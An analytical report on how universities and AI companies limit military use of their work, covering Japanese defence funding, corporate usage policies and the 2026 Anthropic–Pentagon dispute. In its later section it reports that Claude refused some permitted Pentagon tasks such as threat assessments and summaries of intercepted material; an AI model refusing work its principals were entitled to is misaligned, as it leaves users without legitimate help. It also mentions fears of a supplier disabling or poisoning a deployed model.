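The Science Council of Japan's 2017 statement affirmed two earlier ones, from 1950 and 1967, in which the council had renounced research for war and for military purposes. It criticised a programme that the defence ministry's procurement agency had started in 2015 to fund research useful for future equipment. Agency officials, not outside experts, monitored the projects, and the council feared that the government would interfere with their direction and keep results secret. The statement did not order universities to refuse defence money, but in March 2018 Kyoto University announced that it would not conduct any military-related research.

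The ministry's published terms address part of this criticism. Nishiyama (2021) reports in *Academic Research for Defense* that under these terms the ministry does not restrict publication, give researchers secrets or classify their results, and its programme officers do not intervene in the research. The agency repeated the promises on publication and intervention in its guide for 2026 applicants, *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026). These terms contradict a Japanese campaign group's claim, relayed by Beck and colleagues, that researchers would need military permission to publish. They do not address the council's concern about purpose, since the ministry still funds the work for its possible value to defence.

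University applications more than doubled in 2026. In 2025, universities submitted 123 of the 340 applications the ministry received, according to its notice *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025). In 2026 the ministry received 560 applications and funded 47, according to *Đại học Nhật Bản đổ xô xin tài trợ quốc phòng* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. *軍民両用技術の研究盛んに* (2026), a column in the newspaper 世界日報, attributes 291 of that year's applications and 60% of the funded projects, or about 28, to universities.

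Money alone does not explain the change, because large grants were available for years before most of these universities applied. The programme's annual budget rose from 0.3 billion yen in 2015 to 11 billion in 2017, but was only 11.4 billion in 2025, according to the ministry's overview, *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*.

An ninh Thủ đô also reports that the Science Council now considers it unrealistic to separate civilian and military technology completely. The council's tone has changed, but the case for the reviews it requested in 2017 remains. If nobody can sort technologies into civilian and military, a university has more reason to examine each project's partners and likely uses.

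The government now wants more permanent arrangements. In July 2026 it adopted a strategy to set up secure research bases outside universities by fiscal 2030, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. The column on the Lincoln Laboratory criticises the plan because researchers at these bases would work under different rules from those on campus. The news agency Newspim, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reported that the ministry would also fund hubs at universities and national institutes, where publication would be unrestricted "in principle", a phrase that leaves room for exceptions.

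### Conditions on partners, and the right to refuse

A contract condition can restrict more than the other tools because it can cover what a partner does after the research ends. Beck and colleagues recommend that universities' contracts, especially those with defence ministries and arms producers, forbid using the technology in lethal autonomous weapons.

The clause would need a definition, which the university could take from the Geneva report's description of these weapons. It would also have to bind companies that later bought the technology and give the university some right to check compliance. Without that right, the university might learn of a breach only from photographs of a weapon's wreckage. An arms company may refuse these terms, but the university would then learn something about the company's plans before signing.

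The right to decline military work protects the researcher who refuses but does not stop the project. The Bavarian court stressed that researchers can still limit themselves to non-military work. That freedom is easier to use for a professor with a permanent post than for a doctoral student whose supervisor has accepted a defence contract. The student may need another supervisor, another grant and perhaps another year. A university that wants refusal to be a real choice could promise to find replacement funding for anyone who declines.

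### What surveys of universities have found

PAX co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so its study comes from an organisation with a position on autonomous weapons. Beck and colleagues chose examples to illustrate the risk and did not try to measure how common it was. A project concerned them if it combined relevant technology, such as object recognition or target tracking, with close military collaboration. They accepted that other military work, such as automatic take-off or refuelling, is less controversial.

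Their strongest example of technical overlap is Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, which reported spending $172 million in direct Defense Department funding in the year to June 2017. An Army AI task force based there worked on algorithms to identify targets in drone footage. The work was reportedly linked to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing such footage, and allegedly went ahead without notice or publications. If so, students and staff had no chance to object before it began. In Britain, Imperial College London declined to give the campaign group Drone Wars UK details of its military research. Both cases show how little outsiders can check about universities' military research, though neither proves that a university helped to build an autonomous weapon.

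Beck and colleagues made three main recommendations:

- Universities should publicly commit not to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons.
- They should back this with a policy under which an ethics committee assesses every new project, someone examines the possible uses of each technology, and contracts forbid use in such weapons.
- They should make sure that staff know what others are using their technology for, and let them discuss concerns openly.

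A newer British survey by UNA-UK (2022), a charity that supports the work of the United Nations, looked at individual research programmes. Edwards (2023) reports that it covered 13 universities and found 65 programmes at risk of contributing to autonomous weapons, an average of five each. The programmes involved sensors, AI, robotics, mathematical modelling and cooperation between people and machines. "At risk" means that the research could be used in such weapons, so the figure is not a count of weapons projects. The research areas are so broad that a careful survey of almost any large engineering faculty would find some programmes at risk.

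### Object tracking, from paper to product

Suppose a doctoral student funded by a civilian research council writes software that tracks a cyclist in a video even when a bus briefly hides the bicycle. The student publishes a paper and the code, and an arms company eventually uses the method in a munition that selects its own targets. This example is invented, but KAIST's 2018 centre listed object tracking among its projects, and the Carnegie Mellon work involved similar technology.

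| Stage | What could stop it | Why it might continue |
|---|---|---|
| The student applies for a civilian grant | A review of possible uses | The purpose is civilian, and an ordinary ethics board checks only the treatment of people in the videos |
| The student publishes the paper and code | The student's own decision to withhold the code | Publication helps the student's career and has many peaceful uses |
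| A company retrains the software to follow trucks | At most, a licence that forbids weapons use | The university may never find out, and the company can write new code from the paper |
| The company pays the university to make it work on a small drone | A civil clause, project review, a contract condition or refusal by the researchers; a secrecy ban if the work is classified | The contract may mention only "tracking from moving cameras" |
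| The company hires the student | The student's refusal | The university has no control over former students |
| Engineers let a match trigger a strike | A contract condition, if the university worked with the company | Without a contract, no university tool applies |

The university has the most control when the company needs its help. Software that works well on clear daytime video may fail on a shaking infrared camera, and the people who wrote it can often fix this faster than anyone else. When the company asks for that help, the university knows who the customer is and can ask what the product will do. If the university refuses, this may delay the company by months or lead it to choose another method.

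Universities have no reliable way to keep a company from using a published method in a weapon if the company has its own engineers. Withholding the code would slow a small company more than a large one, and it would also slow a rescue service that wanted to use the method to find people lost at sea. A university therefore cannot guarantee that its research will never end up in a weapon, but it can reasonably promise not to help build one.

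### Should universities take the money?

Supporters of defence research often appeal to academic freedom. The column in 世界日報 argues that universities and their researchers should decide for themselves whether to accept defence money, and blames the Science Council for an atmosphere in which they felt they could not. Civil clauses allow a majority to limit what a minority may study, but the plaintiffs in Bavaria saw choosing research partners and ethical standards as part of academic freedom too. The Bavarian court's ruling favours individuals. Yet a professor who wants to do defence research still needs the university's laboratories and contracts, so colleagues have some claim to a say in how the university uses them.

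National defence is a stronger reason for universities to do military research now than when Bremen adopted its clause. The Bavarian government told the court that Russia's attack on Ukraine had shown that Germany again needed capable armed forces, which depend on knowledge and specialists from universities. A country that may have to defend itself can fairly ask its best engineers for help. That need supports defence research in general, but it does not show that any particular weapon should select human targets. A university could help to jam enemy drones and still refuse to help automate the choice of human targets.

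Another argument is that military projects are safer with independent experts inside them. An academic who understands image recognition could warn officers that a system fails in fog, or that its tests included no ambulances. The Australian defence department gave researchers at the University of Queensland and the University of New South Wales A$9 million over five years to study how autonomous weapons could behave ethically. Beck and colleagues object that the project appears to legitimise such weapons, and that its lead researcher wanted to convince people they were "a force for good". That aim is a poor basis for independent criticism, though it doesn't make the research wrong. An insider's warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and Hawley's 1992 warning about the Patriot's automatic mode did not prevent the shootdowns of 2003.

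Critics argue that researchers who improve a weapon share responsibility for what it does. Their share depends on what they could foresee. A student who publishes software that tracks cyclists bears little blame if strangers build it into a munition years later. A team that tunes the software for the munition's camera bears much more, even if its members never see the warhead.

As defence budgets rise, universities give up more potential funding by refusing defence work. The European Defence Fund received 612 proposals for its 2026 calls, about twice as many as two years earlier, after increases of 38% in 2025 and 49% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls*. About €1 billion is available, though the figures do not show how much universities will get. One topic is a semi-autonomous naval vessel. Independent experts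 will help to screen the proposals on ethical grounds, which shows that a defence funder can review more than the treatment of study participants. In South Korea, KAIST joined plans for two more defence research centres in 2025.

Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, argues that defence money can dominate a single department and change what it studies, even when it is only a small part of the university's income. If a university gets 2% of its income from defence but its robotics laboratory gets 40%, the university could afford to turn down a doubtful contract, but the laboratory might have to dismiss staff. So the people who judge the contract should not be the ones whose salaries depend on it.

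## How do companies set limits on military use?

A company that sells access to software can keep changing its terms, monitor some of what customers do, and cut them off, whereas a university loses control of a method once it publishes the paper. How far a company uses these powers depends partly on what kind of limit it has set.

### Five kinds of limit

Suppose a company sells image-recognition software and doesn't want it used to choose targets for an autonomous weapon. The company could publish principles about its own conduct. It could also set a usage policy for customers and suspend anyone who breaks it, or put the limit in its contract with an army, which binds both sides. It can also build the limit into the product, for example by preventing the software from ranking targets, or it can refuse to sell to the army at all.

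| Limit, from weakest to strongest | Who can change it | Can the company see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Published principles | The company alone | Yes, in its own projects, but outsiders usually can't |
| Usage policy | The company alone | Partly, if the software runs on its servers |
| Contract clause | Both parties together | Only as far as the contract gives it access or records |
| Technical restriction | Whoever runs the system | Often, if the company runs it; not if the customer has a copy |
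| Refusal to sell | The company alone | It can check its own sales, but not every resale |

The order is only a rough guide. A contract that allows every lawful use restricts an army less than a usage policy that bans weapons, and a company's managers can reverse a refusal to sell.

Detecting breaches is often harder than writing the rule. A supplier can scan requests automatically if the software runs in its own data centre, but it may learn nothing if the customer runs a copy. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see what the Israeli defence ministry did in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied.

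Secrecy makes this worse, because a supplier may not be allowed to see what a classified system is doing. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI accepted that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". It wants government overseers to have access to high-risk systems, supported where necessary by audit logs and software that detects misuse. That could work well, but the company would depend on officials of the same government that is using the system.

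A supplier keeps more control over its model if it never hands over a copy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract under which the models run only in the cloud, with filters that OpenAI operates. This makes it difficult to put a model inside a munition that must fly without a radio link. It restricts decision-support systems much less, because an officer can use them from a desk.

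### Google and Project Maven

Google wrote its limit on weapons after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, for which it had developed AI that analysed drone footage for the US military. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Digital Trends put the number of signatures at more than 4,000. Google then said it would not renew the contract, about a week before it published its new principles, according to the news report *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

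Pichai presented the principles on 7 June as "concrete standards" that would govern the company's research and business decisions. Google ruled out weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would continue to work with armed forces in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

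It is unclear whether this pledge would have stopped Project Maven. Software that finds trucks in drone footage has many uses, so Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was not to injure people. A critic could have answered that the software directly facilitates injury when an officer uses its results to choose what to bomb. Google's principles did not provide for an outsider to decide between these readings. Later summaries made the pledge sound broader than it was. SiliconANGLE (2025), for example, described it as a promise not to design or deploy AI tools that "could be used for weapons". Such a promise would have ruled out most object recognition.

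On 4 February 2025, Google removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue, including the weapons pledge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). The new text instead describes how Google will work. It promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" and refers to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025).

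When journalists asked why, Google referred them to a blog post by Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. Fortune (2025) noted that the post did not mention the abandoned promises. Hassabis and Manyika explained the revision by saying that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 and that there was now global competition in the field, a point The Verge also reported. They wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

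The first reason is a weak explanation for dropping this pledge. If anything, better image recognition makes a weapons pledge more important, because it makes the software more useful for targeting. The argument about democracies is stronger, since a company that believes its country must keep up with authoritarian rivals has a reason to help that country's armed forces. But it does not explain why Google could not have kept a narrower promise, such as refusing to build weapons that select people as targets without human approval.

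Google made the change weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, but the timing does not prove a connection. Google's relations with the Pentagon had also been improving for years. Senator Markey's office cited a 2021 Wired article about those relations in a letter criticising the new wording as vague. The removal does not show that Google has built a weapon, but employees who object to one can no longer point to a public promise that forbids it.

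### What do the published rules forbid?

A ban on weapons work, a ban on autonomous weapons and a promise to obey the law permit different work, though they can sound similar in a press release. Suppose an arms maker wants help with two products, a munition that searches for enemy radars by itself and a missile that an officer aims. A supplier that bars weapons work would refuse both. One that bars only autonomous weapons would refuse the munition but could work on the missile. One that promises only to obey the law could help with either wherever the government allows it, and US policy allows autonomous weapons after review.

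The table gives the key phrases from four companies' public rules.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" (until January 2024) | No "weapons development, procurement, or use"; national security work needs approval (from November 2026) |
| Anthropic | No systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life" | Also no software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" (by June 2026) |
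| Meta | No "military, warfare" uses of its Llama models | An exception for US defence agencies and contractors (November 2024) |
| Microsoft | "Meaningful human oversight"; no weapons clause (2024) | No use that "can inflict harm on individuals"; still no weapons clause (2025) |

OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare", which The Intercept (2024) discovered, caused some confusion. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that the company had also dropped its ban on weapons development, but the same article quoted OpenAI as saying its tools still could not be used for that. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, a spokesperson said that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that the weapons rule applied to the military too. The change opened up other military work. Palazzolo, in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army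 Near You*, suggested that armed forces could now use the models to interpret data or write software. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that it was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) banned weapons "development, procurement, or use". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, keep that wording and add an explicit requirement for approval of any national security purpose. They also forbid automating high-stakes national security actions without human review. In June, OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International that its policies had "long prohibited" automating such decisions. But OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to its restrictions, case by case.

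OpenAI's July principles suggest how far such an exception might go. They require human judgement over the use of force to be meaningful in practice, and warn that reviewers may defer to the machine or lack the time to check it. Yet appropriate judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People can exercise it beforehand by deciding what type of target the system may engage, for how long and in what area. The principles could therefore permit targeting after closer scrutiny. A munition that searched for one type of warship radar over a small area of sea might qualify, although it would be an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text.

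In February, OpenAI had listed "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) calls the restrictions in its Pentagon contract consistent with the July principles. That could be true if the contract is stricter than the general rule, or if OpenAI does not count a weapon as autonomous when people have set its limits. The contract's clause favours neither explanation. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the restriction depends on the government's rules.

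Anthropic's public ban on weapons work has become more specific. An older version of its policy covered producing, designing and distributing weapons. An intermediate version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, added the design of "weaponization and delivery processes". The June 2026 copy also covers components that help operate a weapon and mounting weapons on drones, and it refers to "lethal or destructive force". Under the older text, an engineer might have argued that a munition for destroying unoccupied radars was not designed to harm people, but the word "destructive" removes that argument.

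Anthropic's ban on using Claude to design or use weapons applies even if an officer approves every shot. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows contracts with selected government customers to relax other rules, such as to permit foreign intelligence analysis, but keeps the weapons restrictions in place. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, also from Anthropic, lists early warning of military activities as an example of permitted work. Intelligence is hard to separate from targeting, however, because a report that locates an enemy headquarters may help a diplomat prevent a war or help an artillery unit hit the building. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic defended a limit on fully autonomous weapons, which is narrower than the ban in its public policy.

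Meta's original ban on military use was among the broadest, but the company had little means of enforcing it. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the Llama models and run them on their own computers. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early version for military use. Meta called this unauthorised, but it could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Within days the company announced an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, while the ban remained for others.

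Microsoft has taken the most general approach. The 2024 *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* limited approved customers to the uses they had described when they registered. The 2025 code is broader and forbids use in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organisations or society. Microsoft supplies defence ministries, so it evidently doesn't apply this rule literally, which would exclude every weapon. The broad wording lets Microsoft act against uses it had not foreseen, and it can withdraw a customer's access at its "sole discretion". But the wording gives engineers very little idea of which military projects Microsoft would refuse.

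### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

In 2025 Microsoft enforced its rules against a military customer, after initially finding no violation. The Associated Press had reported, in a story carried by Fortune, that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It also reported that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to process intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could compare with its own targeting systems. Microsoft reviewed its records, interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. In May it announced it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

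On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call made a more precise allegation, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* recounts their claims that the system stored millions of calls a day and that, according to intelligence sources, the calls had helped to guide air strikes. Nine days later Microsoft commissioned another review, this time from the law firm Covington & Burling.

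On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he wrote that nobody had opened the customer's files and that the reviewers had instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

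A company can tell from its business records that a customer bought an enormous amount of storage, but not whose phone calls are stored there. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. Without those sources, Microsoft might have kept believing that its customer was obeying the rules. Protecting customers' privacy is a good reason not to search their files, but without such searches, enforcement depends partly on leaks.

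Microsoft enforced a ban on mass surveillance of civilians. It did not find that the ministry had broken a rule on weapons, and its cybersecurity work for Israel continued. In *Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch called the decision "an important first step" and asked for a review of all the company's dealings with Israeli authorities. In *Microsoft, come clean about your ties to the Israeli military*, Access Now criticized the company for not disclosing which services it had suspended and which remained active.

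The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance either. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud. A supplier can stop contributing to a use it considers wrong, but the customer may only be delayed if another supplier will take the work.

The head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary left in 2026 after an investigation into its work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The investigation examined employees' conflicting loyalties to the company and the military, according to people familiar with it who are cited in Ynetnews' *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there.

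Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and has given employees a way to report concerns anonymously. It is also re-examining how it manages security clearances in certain countries. An employee with a clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be legally barred from telling headquarters.

### Robots without guns

A company usually can't see how its machines are used after delivery, but it can limit what it makes. In August 2014 Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, publicly promised not to manufacture weaponised robots that remove humans from the loop. It supported an international ban on such weapons but said it would continue to supply its military customers with robots for work such as logistics and reconnaissance.

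In October 2022 Clearpath, Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers set a different limit in an open letter. They promised not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. This applies even when a person controls every shot, as when a soldier fires a robot dog's rifle by remote control. But the companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence, and because their letter was about mobile robots, they did not ask arms companies to stop making autonomous missiles.

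The signatories said they would review customers' intended uses when possible and look into technical features that might reduce the risk. Neither measure is reliable once somebody else owns the robot. A buyer can describe an inspection project and later bolt on a gun, and a modified robot may not need the maker's software. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with rifle-carrying robot dogs that resembled those of Unitree, a Chinese signatory. Unitree said it did not sell to the military, which may well be true, because an army can buy through a dealer, and a maker's promise does not bind the dealer's customers.

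### The case for building the weapons

Some defence companies argue that refusing to build autonomous weapons is the wrong choice. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American arms company Anduril, points out that a land mine cannot distinguish a school bus from a tank. He sees nothing morally superior about such a crude weapon, and thinks better software could spare civilians as long as a person remains accountable for using it. Helsing, a German company that makes strike drones and military AI, describes its purpose as protecting democracies.

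Luckey's comparison is a good argument against mines. It is less persuasive when the alternative to an autonomous weapon is an officer who can see the bus. It also depends on tests in realistic conditions. Holding a commander accountable does not replace control over the weapon.

Helsing's HX-2 drone shows how hard it can be to maintain "human command". The company says that the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, while a human can stay in or on the loop for critical decisions. If jamming cuts the link, a human has to have made those decisions beforehand. An operator who has already confirmed a particular vehicle is using something like terminal guidance, but if the operator has chosen only an area and a type of vehicle, the drone selects the target itself.

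These companies would profit from wider acceptance of autonomy, so there is reason to examine their claims about accuracy closely, though the claims may still be true. Ukraine has a strong interest in drones that work when Russia jams their signals, and an engineer who refused to help develop them would leave its soldiers with a worse weapon.

### What changes a company's rules?

Employees had their clearest success at Google in 2018, when the company gave up a contract and published a pledge within about two months of the petition. Thousands of them objected to one named project and some were willing to resign, which are advantages that are hard to reproduce. At Microsoft, protests continued for months, and two employees who disrupted its anniversary celebration in April 2025 lost their jobs. The press investigation seems to have had a more immediate effect on the September decision, although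 the protests probably helped keep management's attention on the subject.

Customers can push companies to loosen or tighten their limits. The Pentagon is a large potential buyer, and Palazzolo described defence as a lucrative market when OpenAI narrowed its ban. Other customers want a supplier they can trust to protect their data, and Smith mentioned the "business value" of that trust when he explained Microsoft's decision. Microsoft also listed shareholders among those who had expressed concerns about its Israeli business, but shareholders can equally ask why a company is turning down defence revenue. There is less public evidence that shareholders have changed any of these rules.

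Competition makes it harder for a company to limit military use on its own. The Israeli ministry reportedly had somewhere else to move its data, and EFF, an American digital rights group, said that neither Google nor Amazon had replied substantively to its concerns about the companies' human rights commitments. A company that expects a rival to accept the contract has to decide whether to refuse anyway. Refusing can still be worthwhile if the rival's product is worse or switching takes months, but a small supplier of a common product will delay the buyer very little by refusing.

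Ideas of national duty have probably become more influential since 2018. Google now argues that democracies should lead in AI, and OpenAI's July principles say that democracies should not be left without powerful tools while adversaries use them. Many engineers sincerely believe this, and it also suits companies that want defence contracts. As with university research, the argument supports defence work in general but not every use a government proposes. OpenAI says it supports legislation on autonomous weapons because companies should not settle such questions alone, and a law would also have the advantage of applying to its competitors.

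## Can a company hold its line against its own government?

From late 2025 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, to let the armed forces use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might compromise government systems. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one such designation in August 2026, but an appeals court in Washington upheld another a month later.

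### What Anthropic had already agreed to

The fullest account of the contract is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

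The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers have. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a conservative site's summary of the appeals court's opinion, adds weapons development, but Anthropic's published exceptions for government customers keep its ban on designing weapons. Despite the looser policy, the two exclusions had applied to the Pentagon from the start.

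Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on military use. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model was running on military systems, the company could not alter it or shut it down. If an officer had used Claude to choose targets for a drone, Anthropic might never have found out.

Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests, but a model may refuse a task that the contract allows or carry out one that the contract forbids. The two courts later gave contractual limits and trained refusals very different weight.

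### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

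A supplier that accepts this wording can no longer forbid any use of its model that the law permits. American policy lets the military field autonomous weapons after a senior review, so the supplier could not stop the military from using its model to run a weapon that had passed that review.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude was too risky to use, or treat Claude as too important to lose and invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide it without the restrictions.

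Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

On 4 March Anthropic received two letters designating it a supply-chain risk, each under a different law, according to an article on Mondaq. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

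### The case for the limits

Amodei's main argument to the Pentagon was that Anthropic's training and testing gave the company no confidence that Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given what a mistake might do. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and this is more dangerous when nobody is supervising them. Similarly, a company that knows its helicopter engine stalls in sand can reasonably refuse to approve it for desert flights, even if the army knows far more about war.

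The comparison also shows the argument's limit. A commander who badly needs the helicopter may fly it despite a warning, and many people would think that decision belongs to the commander. Anthropic wanted to do more than warn, and its contract forbade the use.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could read the public posts of millions of people, far more than a human agent could, and combine them into profiles, a problem that better technology would make worse.

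Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The case against them

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation raises a serious point about democracy, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argued on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential tool creates uncertainty during operations.

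Michael gave an example of this uncertainty in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Nobody could make that call while a swarm of drones was seconds from a ship. This is Michael's account of a private meeting, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

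The Pentagon could also point to tasks that Claude had refused. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the appeals court record described refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Officials became more worried after an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The executive's question is weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere, because the company took no action and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. But it might still have alarmed an officer who depended on the software.

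The refusals are better evidence, though they have little to do with the two red lines, since summarising an intercepted message is not autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had a legitimate complaint about performance, but the clause it demanded, which permitted every lawful use, would not have fixed the problem. Anthropic would have had to retrain Claude to stop it from refusing.

The argument from uncertainty also partly supports Anthropic. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An unpredictable model is a poor choice for selecting targets without human involvement. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so the same problem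 applies to other companies' models.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have changed little in the short term, and the dispute was mainly about who sets them. Both positions then make sense, because an army with five AI suppliers would not want to keep track of five lists of forbidden uses, and a supplier would not want to rely on an intention that the next defence secretary could abandon.

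### Why did two courts disagree?

The first law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, protects national security systems from an "adversary" who might sabotage them, add harmful functions or otherwise undermine them. Just Security described it as a narrow power to protect the most sensitive military systems. No American company had publicly received this designation before, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*.

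The second law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 act on federal purchasing. It covers "any person" who might manipulate a technology in a way that disrupts how it works. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that a supplier challenges this kind of designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

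| | Lin, in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What Anthropic had done | Argued openly over contract terms | Trained Claude to refuse some lawful tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic rejected its terms |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

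Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, and said that if the Pentagon was worried, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Her final ruling on 27 August was based on a much fuller record.

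The evidence for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to a different official. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic explained that it had no access to installed models, the government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it.

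Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael had written that the risk increased partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and had not properly considered milder measures. Anthropic lost on one main claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

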